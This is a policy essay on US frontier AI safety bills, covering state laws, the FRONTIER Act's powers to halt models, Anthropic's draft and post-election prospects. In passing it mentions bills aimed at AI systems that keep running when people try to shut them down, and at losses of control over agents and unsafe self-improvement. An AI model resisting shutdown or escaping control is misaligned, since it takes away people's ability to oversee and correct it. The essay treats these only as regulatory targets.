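Defenders of uniform definitions reply that uniformity saves money and makes developers easier to compare. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* notes that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can write one set of documents for both. Common domains also allowed Emmerson and colleagues to score 18 models on one scale. The savings are smaller than one would expect from the matching definitions, because other rules still differ. For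 example, California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

Both advantages come from sharing a minimum list, which doesn't have to be closed. The states could keep their three items and all add the same residual clause. Illinois also offers a way to reduce duplication without overriding state law. A developer can comply with the Illinois act by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. New York has a similar provision, but only for incident reports.

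### Halting a model and looking for a danger

The case for a closed list is much stronger when the law allows the government to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect before any hearing and last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

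A mistaken order could be very expensive. Suppose that halting a widely used model for 45 days costs its developer and customers $500 million, while the market simulation still costs $2 million. If either step were certain to prevent a $3 billion loss, the simulation would be worth its cost whenever the chance of a crash was above 1 in 1,500, but the halt only if the chance was above 1 in 6. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a law can use a vague definition for a duty to investigate. A developer that investigates a harmless possibility loses some staff time, whereas one whose model the secretary wrongly halts loses weeks of revenue, and its customers may lose a tool they depend on.

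Fair notice also matters more when people can go to prison, because nobody should be imprisoned over a dispute about what "severe" means. A secretary who disliked a company could find a severe risk in almost any advanced model. A list of prohibited conduct gives a judge something definite to check.

Anthropic's draft takes this reasoning furthest. It has the shortest list, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anyone could halt a model. Anthropic could receive such an order, so it has an interest in making them rare. That is a reason to examine the list carefully, but the argument about damaging mistakes doesn't depend on who makes it. According to Baker Botts, the draft would also require developers to test for "serious risks". If that phrase covers more than the list for halting, the draft sensibly separates what developers must test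 for from what can justify halting a model.

The word "imminent" may limit the secretary less than it appears to. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a model that might help someone make a nerve agent five years from now arguably poses a present risk. Baker Botts describes Anthropic's draft as requiring a near-term risk, which is clearer.

A closed list still leaves a gap in the secretary's emergency powers. If the secretary learned that trading agents were about to crash the market, the FRONTIER Act would provide no power to stop the model behind them. The bill already limits abuse through its severity threshold, its time limits and a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order. With those protections, a residual clause for other imminent harms of the same size might be tolerable. Whether to add one is a much closer question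 than whether developers should have to look for such harms.

Other bills do not list harms. The AI Kill Switch Act, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) dates to 23 July, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. According to Crowell & Moring, the secretary of homeland security could also order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This power requires less guessing about future harms, but it can be used only after harm has begun. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, lists capabilities instead of harms. It would bar the release of systems that can, for example, keep operating when a person tries to shut them down.

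The main weakness of the FRONTIER Act's design is that a single definition determines what developers must assess, what auditors examine, when the secretary can halt a model and much of what states may no longer regulate. A definition narrow enough for halting a model is too narrow for deciding which risks developers must assess. Congress could write two definitions, so that developers must assess any foreseeable harm above the severity threshold but the secretary can halt a model only for listed conduct.

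### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take their seats in January. President Trump suggested in September that existing law was adequate. Democrats can't pass an AI law by themselves, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

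| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, with 11 cosponsors in mid-November; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in 2025; not enacted |
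| Warner's SAFE AI Act | Proposed in July 2026; not enacted |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation; no agreed bill |

Trahan may pursue the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If Trahan succeeds, the federal list will be a minimum that states can add to, which would answer much of the entrenchment argument.

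The Senate talks had stalled before the elections. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had no agreement and that any committee vote on amendments would have to wait for the session after the elections. No agreed bill appears to have followed. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, would normally succeed Cruz as chair in January. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October. Crowell & Moring say it would require developers to report losses of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and unsafe self-improvement.

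Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards that independent bodies verify, with fines for violations. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January, two days before he takes his seat. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the time he does will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
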